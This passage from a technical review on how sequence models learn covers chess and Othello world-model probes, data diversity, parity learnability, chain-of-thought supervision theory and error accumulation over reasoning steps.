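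The added board-state loss barely changed how often attacks succeeded. On 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to nearly 100%, while the strongest attack's success rate went from 97.2% to 97.6%. The researchers also attacked the model trained without this loss by steering games towards positions that the probe misread. When that model made an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in 86% of cases. In these cases, the information needed to reject the move was present in the model, but its output did not depend on it.

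The added loss trains the model to predict the board states but never gives it those states as input. The loss may have failed partly because the probe read the last layer, leaving no later layers that could use the board information. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that board information in earlier layers affects the model's output, or that supervising it there would help.

Larger datasets made models more robust under all four objectives, but every model made three passes over its data, so the models with more games also trained for more steps. Training on good games made next-token models look sounder than they were. The strongest attack succeeded against the Lichess model about 39% of the time, but this rose to 67% when play began after 20 random moves and 86% after 60, from positions the model had not seen in training.

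Many models also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. This was most common in models trained on large datasets with the legal-move distribution. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models do not represent the board independently of game length. However, their main models learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never updated the vectors for positions beyond the longest game. Models with a different position encoding could sometimes make legal moves past that point, but they were less sound overall.

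### Data diversity as a rival explanation

The Othello model that came close to the true rules was trained on synthetic games. A second model from Li and colleagues, trained with the same objective on championship games, scored 0.00 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the championship model's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed valid, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game model. Strong players avoid bad moves, so their games give a model little evidence about whether an absent move is illegal or just poor.

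The street map results support the same conclusion. The model trained on random walks, which include routes that a sensible driver would never take, came closest to the real map. The amount of data alone cannot explain this, because the dataset with altered street lengths had 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest paths but did not improve compression. The effect of model size also depended on the dataset. An 89-million-parameter model predicted held-out routes better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one on the smallest dataset, but worse on the other two.

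Gibson and colleagues isolated the effect of diversity more cleanly. They generated sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with its own table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in a sequence from one chain. The transformer could generalise by counting how often each state had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Or it could memorise all K tables, work out which chain had produced the sequence and use that chain's table. Memorising gives good predictions from a shorter sequence but fails on new chains.

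The number of chains decided the outcome while the objective stayed the same:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them.
- With more, it first learned the counting method, which worked on new chains, and later replaced it with memorised tables.
- Above roughly 7,000 chains, it should keep the counting method indefinitely. This threshold is an estimate from how the time before memorisation grew with K.

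The process behind the training data was a choice among K particular chains, and the memorising model learned all of them. It did not learn the method that works for the wider family from which the researchers drew those chains. Wang and colleagues describe this pull towards the training set.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model forms a counting circuit relative to a memorising one. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer as K grows. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the model the chain's identity as an extra input, memorising became faster and the threshold rose about tenfold. Near 94 chains, models that differed only in their random starting parameters could end up either memorising or counting.

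The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the threshold rose about exponentially with the size of the internal summary until the summary could hold a whole table. Removing one layer from the part that reads the summary lowered the threshold tenfold. A larger model may therefore need more diverse data before it stops replacing a general method with stored answers. This partly supports the claim that next-token models overfit as they grow, but only when the data are not diverse enough for the model's size.

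Data diversity can also interact with the objective, because a different target or input could change which circuit forms first. A comparison of objectives on a single dataset may show a large gap only because the dataset lies near a threshold for one of them. Diversity alone is also not enough. Even with training on 10 million random chess games, the strongest attack still forced an error in at least 97% of games under every objective, and the random-walk model still failed half of the compression tests.

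## Why intermediate steps make hard functions learnable

More varied data often helps a model learn the rules behind its training sequences, as it did with the random walks through Manhattan. But gradient descent makes almost no progress on some functions, however much data it has, even when the model is large enough to represent them. Parity is the standard example, and theorists have worked out in detail how intermediate steps make it learnable.

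### Why the gradient carries so little information

In the hard version of the problem, only some of the bits affect the answer, and the learner doesn't know which. Suppose each input has four bits and the answer is the parity of the first, third and fourth. A learner that uses the first and third bits but misses the fourth will be right only half the time, because the fourth bit is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged. Its accuracy will be no better than guessing until it has found all three bits.

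Gradient descent relies on partial credit of this kind, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how little of it parity provides. Write each bit as 1 or −1, so that a parity is the product of the bits that count. Let h(x) be the correct answer for input x, p(x) the model's output, and ∇p(x) the change in that output as each parameter changes. With a squared loss, the gradient is

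E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is the same whichever bits count. Only the second depends on the target, and it measures how strongly h correlates with ∇p.

There are 2ᵈ possible parities of d bits, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. No fixed function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own mean square. If G² is an upper limit on the mean square of ∇p, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has an average squared size of at most

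G²/2ᵈ.

Its typical size is at most about G/33,000 with 30 bits and G/4,000,000,000 with 64 bits. With 64 bits, it is so small that rounding would erase it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on numbers the size of G.

The bound holds for any architecture, however large the network. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors trained a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every parity, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) concludes more generally that if the gradient hardly varies with the target, training will probably give the same result whatever the target is.

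Other learning methods can avoid this limit. Each example is a linear equation about which bits count, and Gaussian elimination can solve the system with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, as Kim and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and starts from carefully constructed parameters. The difficulty also depends on not knowing which bits count. When every bit counts, as in the earlier four-bit example, a suitable recurrent network can learn the task.

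### Wies and colleagues: two inputs at a time

A trace can replace the problem of finding the hidden subset with a series of much smaller problems. If each step combines two earlier tokens, there are only 2,016 pairs to choose from among 64 input bits, compared with about 1.8 billion billion subsets of 32 bits. The function that combines them is also simple. If bits are written as 0 and 1 and s is the sum of the two tokens, then 2(s − 1)² − 1 equals 1 when the tokens match and −1 when they differ.

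Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors had already used extra targets to restore the gradient signal in an experiment on images. Each example contained k pictures, each showing a line, and the answer was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. One network scored each picture, and a second combined the scores. With a loss on the answer alone, training worked for one or two pictures and failed completely for three. When they added a loss on each picture's slope, the networks quickly learned the task for every k tested. They also measured a much higher signal-to-noise ratio in the gradient. The slopes served only as extra targets, since the second network still took the first one's scores as input.

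They did not prove that training with the extra labels must succeed. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, supplied such a proof for a simple recurrent network. Their target is the parity of an unknown half of d bits, and their trace combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. If bits 1, 4, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit input count, the trace is

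- the parity of bits 1 and 4
- the parity of bits 6 and 7
- the parity of those two results, which is the answer.

The network receives the correct earlier steps during training, and the loss counts the steps and the answer but not the input bits.

The proof bounds the number of training updates needed, and this bound grows polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that any one target depends on. With the trace, that number is two, however long the input is. Without it, the answer depends on d/2 bits, and an earlier result on full gradient descent implies that the error stays close to one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d. Kim and Suzuki later pointed out that this lower bound allows some error in each gradient and holds only if the errors are of a kind that hides the signal.

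Wies and colleagues also addressed compounding errors. The chance of a wrong final answer at inference is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, each measured with a correct prefix. If each of 31 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. Errors accumulate, but a long trace of easy steps can still be far more accurate than one hard prediction.

The result extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute such a function, and a trace can list each gate's output in order. Each step then depends on only a few earlier tokens, so the same theorem applies. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from questions and answers alone. This separation is stronger than the one for parity because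 it also rules out alternatives such as Gaussian elimination.

The theory covers recurrent networks, so Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on the parity task. With 32-bit inputs, the transformer learned the task easily when trained on traces, but when trained on answers alone it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

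### Malach: linear predictors

Malach showed that the learner can be much weaker than a recurrent network if the steps suit it. A linear next-token predictor gives each possible token a score, which is a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, and outputs the token with the highest score. Such a model can't compute even the parity of two bits directly. It can do so with one intermediate token:

- Write a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and a = 0 otherwise.
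- Answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

For the input 1, 1, the intermediate token is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. For 1, 0, the intermediate token is 0 and the second sum is 1, so the answer is 1. Each decision is linear, but choosing a discrete token between them makes the combined computation non-linear.

Repeating this builds larger computations. A circuit of gates that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold can carry out any efficient program, with a number of gates polynomial in the program's running time. A linear predictor can output the value of one gate per token. Training is feasible because Malach's model has a separate linear classifier for each position, and linear classifiers are easy to learn. A whole trace of T tokens will be correct with probability at least 1 − ε if each classifier's error rate is at most ε/T. Malach concludes that for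 any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset of traces from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate it.

Learning from intermediate steps requires a dataset that contains suitable ones. Malach's proof generates this dataset from a linear predictor that already simulates the target program, so whoever prepares the data must know the program and translate it into steps that the model can learn. Which steps are easy also depends on the learner. A linear predictor cannot learn the running parities that suit a recurrent network or a transformer unless extra tokens are added between them. It also has separate weights for each position, so learning a procedure for 50-bit inputs gives it no weights for the 51st bit.

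Malach also trained a small, attention-free non-linear network to multiply four-digit numbers, using traces that spelled out the multiplication procedure. It got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right, matching a published 7-billion-parameter transformer trained on less detailed steps. A 70-million-parameter transformer trained on the detailed traces got only 72% of individual digits right. So a good trace doesn't make every architecture succeed within a given training budget.

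### Kim and Suzuki: one layer of a transformer

Kim and Suzuki extended the analysis to transformers. They train a model to compute the parity of an unknown set of k out of d bits, with the same pairwise trace. The model has one attention layer, whose weights depend only on token positions, followed by a fixed function that turns the average of two attended tokens into their parity. The model can therefore combine two bits before training, and only has to learn which two to attend to at each step.

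The first result is a lower bound for training without steps on a finite set of examples. If the number of examples is exponential in d, training needs more than any polynomial number of updates. The bound is much weaker if the number of examples is only polynomial. With more than about d¹¹⁺ᵉ examples, for some positive e, training needs more than roughly dᵉᐟ⁴ updates. The theorem therefore requires about d¹⁵ examples, or around 10²⁷ for 64-bit inputs, to show that training needs at least about d updates. The bound strengthens with more data because two parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs but only approximately half of a finite sample. The proof also assumes that each gradient contains a small error, chosen adversarially to hide what signal there is.

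With intermediate steps and teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough. The proof relies on identifying the two tokens that determine each step. If bits are written as 1 and −1, multiplying a step by its correct two tokens gives 1 in every example. For any other pair, the product is sometimes 1 and sometimes −1, so the products mostly cancel when summed. Over 100,000 examples with 64-bit inputs, the sum is 100,000 for the correct pair and roughly 650 at most for any other, ignoring constant factors. One large update therefore concentrates attention on the right positions for every step at once. This requires somewhat more than d² examples for d-bit inputs, and one update is enough partly because the model has so little to learn.

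Without teacher forcing, the model has to use its own steps as input during training, while the loss still compares each one with the correct step. Early mistakes then corrupt the inputs to later steps and obscure their gradients. Kim and Suzuki proved that the model can still learn in log₂ k updates, where k is the number of relevant bits (five updates for 32 bits), by learning one level of the tree at a time. They had to add a mask that lets each step attend only to earlier levels, a filter that blanks out later steps while the earlier ones are uninformative, and rounding of the weights. The filter checks the model's output on extra unlabelled random strings.

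They then trained versions of the model on 100,000 examples with 64-bit inputs, using ordinary small updates. The table shows the results when the output depended on 32 of those bits.

| Training | Are the steps targets? | Steps in the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | no | the model's own | no progress |
| Steps, no teacher forcing | yes | the model's own | loss on steps falls, but the answer never improves |
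| Steps, with filter | yes | the model's own, filtered | learns level by level |
| Steps, with teacher forcing | yes | correct | learns |

The answer-only model failed even though it had the extra computation of generating 30 intermediate tokens before its answer. Adding the steps as targets was not enough either, because one unlearned level left the final answer at chance. Models succeeded only when they had both step targets and protection from bad inputs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two models that trained on their own steps with step targets also used the mask, but it separates the effect of the labels from that of the inputs better than experiments that simply add a trace. In the image experiment, targets alone were enough, perhaps because only one level lay between the pictures and the answer.

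### What a transformer can compute with steps

Apart from their effect on gradients, written steps let a transformer do longer sequential computations. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but each token it writes becomes input to the next pass through those layers, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the trace.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises the known limits on what transformers of fixed depth can compute, which hold under assumptions about numerical precision and other details. Without a trace, they can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class computable by fixed-depth circuits with polynomially many threshold gates. A trace whose length grows only logarithmically with the input's length doesn't take them beyond that class. With a trace of polynomial length, they can compute anything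 a computer can in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is a much larger class.

Parity shows how the two explanations differ. It is in TC⁰ because two layers of threshold gates can compute it. The first layer tests whether at least one relevant bit is 1, whether at least two are, and so on. The second layer adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on, which gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A fixed-depth model can therefore represent the parity of any subset without writing intermediate steps, and the difficulty is finding the right parameters. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, training a transformer with more layers on the answer alone didn't help.

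On other tasks, intermediate steps may help both by giving the model more room to compute and by supplying a training signal. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether two marked nodes were connected in a graph that formed either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes. Answer-only training became rapidly harder as n grew. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates when n was 7 or more, and models with up to 85 million parameters showed the same trend. A transformer learned the task easily when its training traces followed the cycle from one marked node. The limits of a fixed-depth model could matter for very large graphs, but they are unlikely to explain a failure on 14 nodes. Abbe and colleagues also proved, for a variant of this task and under technical assumptions, that letting a model write unsupervised intermediate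 tokens doesn't make the task learnable.

### Coarse or missing steps

The learning theorems require a trace in which every step is easy. A trace can skip steps by combining m tokens at a time instead of two. Malach showed that this shortens the trace by a factor proportional to m, but learning each step by gradient descent becomes exponentially harder as m grows. The table applies this to an unknown set of 32 bits out of 64, counting the sets of bits that the first step might combine.

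| Bits combined at each step | Steps, including the answer | Possible sets for a first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.4 billion |
| 32 | 1 | 1.8 billion billion |

Cutting the number of steps from 31 to 11 might be reasonable, but with 5 steps, each one is already a hard parity problem. A trace that looks detailed can therefore fail if it skips one difficult part of the computation. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a number of intermediate labels that stays fixed as the input grows could give a comparable advantage.

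All these results also assume that the steps are correct. None of the positive theorems covers traces with mistakes or explanations written after someone already knew the answer. For parity, whoever writes the steps must know which bits count, and the trace reveals this to the learner. The theorems therefore show that step supervision can teach a known procedure that gradient descent would not find from answers, but not that it helps a model discover a procedure nobody has supplied.

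### When correct prefixes help and when they hurt

Teacher forcing makes Kim and Suzuki's transformer learn parity, but on path-star graphs it let models skip the search they needed to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no contradiction between the failure they found on these graphs and the positive results of Malach and of Wies and colleagues. The first step of the path depends on tracing the path back from the goal, and the training sequence doesn't include that trace before the first step.

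Learnability therefore depends on whether every token in the sequence is easy to compute from the tokens before it. Abbe and colleagues capture much of this with a measure called globality, the smallest number of input tokens that together give more than negligible information about a target, for an observer who also knows how often each token occurs. The globality of a sequence is the highest globality of any token in it, given the tokens before. The parity of k hidden bits has a globality of k if k is at most half the input length, but including running parities in the trace lowers it to 2. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that standard transformers can efficiently begin to learn a target only if its globality stays constant as the input grows.

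The order of a trace can change how hard it is to learn, even when its content stays the same. In the four-bit example, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the answer. Moving the answer to the front gives 1, 1, 1, 0. The loss is still next-token prediction with correct prefixes, but the model must now produce the full parity before any intermediate step. With a long input and a hidden subset, that first token is as hard to learn as in answer-only training, while the others remain easy. Reversing the path in the path-star task had the opposite effect.

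This criterion is more reliable for identifying sequences a model can learn than for ruling others out. Frydenlund's models learned the first step of some path-star graphs with the answer order unchanged, once their training data included shorter versions of the same search. A sequence can also contain a hard token even when its average loss is low. On a 100-token path where one token is a coin flip between two arms and the rest are certain, the average loss is only about 0.007 per token, but half the paths are wrong.

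## How many examples intermediate steps save, and how far the learned steps extend

Gradient descent fails to learn parity over a hidden set of bits because it can't find the right set, even with enough data. A 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ possible sets, and a learner that could search them all would need at most about 9,800 labelled examples to be 99% accurate with 99% confidence. A second body of theory covers how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them is likely to be right on new questions, assuming the learner can always find such a rule.

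### One rule applied many times

Joshi and colleagues study a next-token rule that runs autoregressively for T steps, with the last token as the answer. The same rule applies at every step, just as a transformer uses the same weights for every token. If each step instead has its own rule, as in Malach's linear predictors, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T, even if the learner sees every step.

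The learner knows a class of candidate rules, one of which produced the data, and trains on either the answers alone or the full traces. In both cases, the test is whether it gets the final token right on new questions.

If the class contains N rules, then

(2/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough under either kind of supervision for an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the trace doesn't appear, because N next-token rules can produce at most N different ways of answering questions. The figure for parity comes from this formula, with N = 2⁶⁴ and both ε and δ at 0.01.

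A class whose rules have real-valued weights is infinite, so theorists usually measure its size by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. Rules of the form "output 1 if x is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

Traces can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn these classes. With binary tokens and a VC dimension of d, Joshi and colleagues show that about d log T examples are enough if the learner sees the traces, and about dT if it sees only the answers. Some classes do need about that many answers. For example, with d = 10 and T = 100, there is a class where, for any learner that has seen fewer than 500 answers, some rule gives it an 80% chance of being wrong at least a quarter of the time.

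The difference comes from the number of prefixes to which a candidate rule might be applied. One hundred questions with 20-step traces contain 2,000 prefixes, and the learner knows all of them. If the steps are hidden, each question could lead to about a million prefixes, depending on the rule. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of prefixes, so it grows as log T when the learner sees the T-step trace and as log 2ᵀ, which is proportional to T, when it doesn't.

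This saving is in the number of examples, but an example with a trace has T targets, while an answer-only example has one. In the worst case for answer-only training, it needs about dT examples where training on traces needs about d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so both use a similar number of supervised tokens. Traces also make it easier to find a rule that fits, since the learner can check each step separately. Joshi and colleagues show that finding such a rule from traces is tractable whenever finding one for single tokens is, but finding one from answers alone may not be.

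### Do longer traces need more examples?

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* proves that with answers only, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class of rules. Training on traces can therefore reduce that number by anything from nothing to a factor of about T. The paper also proves that no measure resembling the VC dimension can identify in general the classes for which the answer-only number grows more slowly than T.

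It also removes the factor of log T for learners that see the traces, but replaces it with the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹. For d = 10, that is 2,048, whereas log₂ T is about 20 for a trace of a million tokens, so in such a case the older bound is better at any practical length. The new bound is tighter for linear classifiers and many other natural classes, where the dual VC dimension is about the same size as d.

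Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, avoid both factors by training several predictors, each on a random resample of the traces, and choosing every token by majority vote. A single predictor that fits all its training traces can still err in a new one, and a longer trace has more steps where it can err. They cite a proof by Li that, for some classes, a single predictor's error grows with log T. But different predictors tend to err at different steps, so most of them are right at any given step.

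They need about log₂(2T/δ) predictors, which for δ = 0.01 is 18 for a 1,000-token trace and 28 for a million tokens. Generation then takes 18 or 28 times as much computation, though Altabaa and colleagues show how to train a single predictor to imitate the vote, using extra questions without answers. For binary tokens, the number of labelled examples is within a constant factor of the minimum possible. In this theory, learning to write a long trace takes no more examples than learning to predict one token.

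For transformers, length does matter slightly. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied models with W parameters and L layers, whose attention selects the highest-scoring positions instead of taking a softmax average. If C is the combined length of the question and trace, the number of examples grows roughly as

L × W × log(CW)/ε.

This is consistent with the bounds that don't depend on T, because those are stated for a fixed VC dimension. With a longer context, attention can draw on more positions, so the same number of parameters can produce more patterns of output. The effect is small, since lengthening the context from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the bound for a million-parameter model by a third.

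| Class of rules | Examples needed with answers only | Examples needed with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | no dependence on T | no dependence on T |
| Infinite, fixed VC dimension | between constant and proportional to T | log T for one predictor, no dependence on T with voting |
| Hard-attention transformers | open | log of the context length |

Yang and colleagues also show that matching every token of every training trace is close to the best strategy for these transformers. In the worst case, no learner could succeed with substantially fewer examples, even by concentrating on the steps that predict the answer. Their theorem does not cover ordinary softmax attention, for which the best known upper bound on the VC dimension grows polynomially with length. It also does not address how a learner would find parameters that fit. Because it is a worst-case result in which the number of examples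 exceeds the number of parameters, it can't explain why a much larger model generalises from less data.

### What a trace rules out

A trace saves examples only if it helps the learner reject wrong rules. In *CoT Information* (2025), Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty measure how well it does so. For each rival rule whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, take the probability that it reproduces both the correct trace and the correct answer on a random question. The CoT information is the smallest value of

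−ln P(same trace and same answer)

over all such rivals. The higher it is, the fewer examples the learner needs, because even the most elusive rival soon produces a trace that doesn't match.

Suppose the input has 11 random bits. The true rule answers 1 if bits 1 to 10 are all 1. A rival rule uses bit 11 in place of bit 10. The two rules give different answers only if bits 1 to 9 are all 1 and bits 10 and 11 differ, which happens for one input in 1,024. Suppose the trace also copies out the ten bits that the rule uses. The two rules' traces then differ whenever bits 10 and 11 differ, which is half the time.

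| What the learner sees | Chance of a match | −ln of that chance | Examples to reject the rival with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,023/1,024 | 0.001 | about 4,700 |
| Trace of all ten bits | 1/2 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Trace of bits 1 to 9 | 1,023/1,024 | 0.001 | about 4,700 |

The trace in the last row is long and correct, but both rules produce it on every question, so it adds no information about which one is right. The measure stays above zero only because the answers still differ occasionally. It also depends on the full set of rival rules, so a trace that quickly eliminates almost all of them can still score poorly because of one.

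The proof by Yang and colleagues contains a more elaborate trace of this kind. Their transformer counts down from its input, lists every binary string of a certain length, and then looks up one bit in the list. Many transformers in the class write the same text and differ only in which bit they look up. The model uses the text as a lookup table, but a learner gets no information from it about the final token, so a trace can help a model compute an answer without helping anyone learn the rule.

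Altabaa and his co-authors tested the measure in simulations. They repeatedly picked a random rule that fitted the data, both with traces and with answers alone. Traces reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the measure predicted a factor of about 600.

Like the results on parity, all of this theory assumes that the traces contain no mistakes. It also assumes that one fixed rule generated them all and that each question has a single correct trace. Worked solutions by different people don't meet that last condition, since two correct proofs of a theorem may share few steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* suggests that a more realistic theory would allow several correct outputs.

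### How steps add error

These guarantees apply to new questions from the same distribution, with traces of the same length. A model may also need to answer harder questions than it trained on by breaking them into familiar ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give the example of a model that has learned to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add, but has never seen 7 × 26. It can proceed as follows:

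- 7 × 2 = 14
- 10 × 14 = 140
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

They split the error of such a model into two parts. The first is the error it would make on the last question, 140 + 42, if all the earlier answers were correct. The steps help here because that question resembles the training data and 7 × 26 does not. The second is the error from reaching the wrong last question. If the model answers 15 to the first question, it then correctly computes 150 + 42 and gets 192. The total error is at most the sum of the two parts.

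How fast the second part grows depends on whether later steps shrink or magnify earlier errors. Suppose a change in a question alters the model's answer by at most a times as much, and a change in earlier questions and answers alters the next question by at most b times as much. In the main case, Zhang and colleagues bound the growth by a sum of powers of ab, with one term for each earlier step.

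| ab | 10 earlier steps | 50 earlier steps | 100 earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

When ab is 0.9, the bound is barely larger for a trace of 100 steps than for one of 50, but when ab is 1.1, it is more than 100 times as large. Errors can still grow exponentially when ab is below 1 if a is below 1 but b is above 1, because the procedure can carry a wrong question forward without passing it through the model again.

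Any bound of this kind requires some stability. Zhang and colleagues construct cases in which a model is arbitrarily close to correct on every question and exactly right on the correct last question, yet its final answer has the largest possible error. A sudden jump in the model's answers, the procedure or the way the error is scored is enough to cause this. Their analysis also assumes that someone supplies the procedure for breaking up the question, so it doesn't cover a model that has to learn the procedure from traces while learning to answer.

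### When there is a best number of steps

If a model's steps are slightly wrong, taking a few may help but taking many may hurt. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, worked out when further steps start to hurt in a model simple enough to solve. Each task is a linear regression with D unknown weights. The model sees L examples, each a list of D numbers and a label, and estimates the weights. It is trained on a single update with the correct weights as the target, without traces. At inference, it applies the same update repeatedly to its own estimate.

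Whether this works depends on whether the number of training tasks, M, is above a threshold. With no noise and twice as many examples as unknown weights, their formula puts the threshold at M = 3.5D, where D is the number of unknown weights, so 96 weights require 336 tasks. Above the threshold, each further step improves the estimate. Below it, the error first falls and then grows without limit, so there is a best number of steps. Just below the threshold, halving the shortage of tasks doubles the best number of steps.

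More steps cannot make up for information missing from the question either. If a task has half as many examples as unknown weights, even a model trained on unlimited tasks converges to the wrong weights and keeps half of its initial error, however many steps it takes.

### Learning gradient descent from a few steps

In a later paper, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, added traces to the training data. Each trace lists K steps of gradient descent on a regression task. Write X for the table of example inputs, y for their labels, η for the step size and sₖ for the estimate after k steps. Starting from zero, the correct next step is

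sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − (η/L) X(Xᵀsₖ − y).

The learner is a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. It receives the examples and the correct current estimate, and its target is the next estimate. After some simplifications, its prediction is

sₖ + (1/L) X(XᵀAsₖ + ηy),

where A is a D × D table of numbers and the only part that training changes. If A has −η along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the two formulas are identical and the model has learned gradient descent. At inference it uses its own estimates, and it may continue for many more than K steps.

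Takanami and Pehlevan write α for L/D, the number of examples per unknown weight, and τ for M/D, the number of training tasks per unknown weight. The outcome depends on α and on what they call the training budget,

φ = τ(K − 1).

The budget counts K − 1 steps because the first step starts from an estimate of zero. A times zero is zero whatever A contains, so that step gives no information about A. If every trace had only one step, a model could not learn the procedure from any number of tasks.

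As the model becomes large, it recovers gradient descent exactly when φ exceeds both 1 and 1/α. This is because A has D² unknown entries, and the useful steps must supply more equations than that. If each task has at least D examples, each useful step supplies D equations, so the model needs M(K − 1)D > D², or φ > 1. If each task has only L < D examples, each useful step reveals what A does in only L directions and so supplies L equations. The condition then becomes M(K − 1)L > D², or φ > 1/α.

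For D = 96, the number of tasks needed is:

| Examples per task | α | Traces of 2 steps | Traces of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 2 | more than 96 | more than 24 |
| 60 | 0.625 | more than 153 | more than 38 |

Adding three steps to each trace reduces the number of tasks needed by a factor of four. Above the threshold, a model trained on two-step traces can correctly continue gradient descent for as many steps as required. The earlier model needed 336 tasks at α = 2 just to keep repeated updates stable. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the models differ in which part of the update they can learn.

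Longer traces can replace additional tasks only because each step in this setting adds a new direction. A trace that repeats itself would add tokens but no new equations. Replacing tasks with longer traces also assumes that the traces are perfect. Successive estimates become more alike as gradient descent converges, so even slight noise in the traces would probably make late steps less useful than early ones.

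### Four kinds of long-run behaviour

Below the threshold, the model still fits every training step perfectly. Many different tables A fit the steps this well, and a small penalty in the training loss on large entries selects the table with the smallest entries. The model's behaviour past the training length depends on the budget and on the number of examples per task. The boundaries φ₋ and φ₊ in the table below vary with α.

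| Examples per unknown weight | Budget | Error after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any | φ above both 1 and 1/α | same as true gradient descent |
| α < 1 | between φ₊ and 1/α | stays bounded |
| α < 1 | between φ₋ and φ₊ | grows exponentially |
| α < 1 | below φ₋ | grows as the square of the number of steps |
| α > 1 | below 1 | grows as the square of the number of steps |

To see where the growth comes from, follow the estimate z in one direction. Each update multiplies it by some number r and adds a constant c from the examples:

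z → rz + c.

In correct gradient descent, r is below 1 and z settles. With c = 0.1 and r = 0.9, it approaches 1. If the model has learned nothing about this direction, r is exactly 1. The model then adds the same correction at every step without accounting for those it has already made, so z reaches 5 after 50 steps and 10 after 100. The squared error grows as the square of the number of steps, which Takanami and Pehlevan describe as accumulation. If the model has learned something wrong and r is 1.1, z reaches about 116 after 50 steps and 13,800 after 100, which they describe as amplification. These are the same sums as in Zhang and colleagues' bound, multiplied by 0.1.

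When each task has more examples than unknown weights, a model below the threshold fails only in the slower way. With 96 weights and 48 two-step traces, it performs gradient descent correctly in the 48 directions that its training estimates covered and drifts in the other 48. With more training data, it performs gradient descent correctly in more directions.

When there are fewer examples than weights, more training can make long reasoning worse before it makes it better. On a very small training budget, the model largely ignores its current estimate and adds nearly the same correction at each step, so errors accumulate. On a larger budget, it learns to use its estimate, but the examples don't determine how it should do so in every direction. In some directions it wrongly magnifies the estimate, and the error grows exponentially. With a still larger budget, the model enters the bounded phase,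 in which unstable directions may remain but the examples in the question no longer push the estimate along them. Finally, the traces determine all of A, and the model recovers gradient descent.

Takanami and Pehlevan compare the middle of this process to learning to sort from lists without repeated items. Sorting [2, 1, 3] gives the same result as removing duplicates and then sorting, so a learner could follow either rule and match every example. The two rules give different results only on lists with repeated items, such as [1, 2, 2, 3].

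Training all the attention weights instead of only A produced the same pattern. With 32 unknown weights, 24 examples per task and two-step traces, both a linear-attention model and a two-head softmax model had fairly low long-run error on small budgets and rapidly growing error on intermediate ones. On larger budgets, both models became stable well beyond the training length. In the softmax model, the transition between accumulation and amplification was too gradual to separate the two. Its r changes with the current estimate rather than staying fixed.

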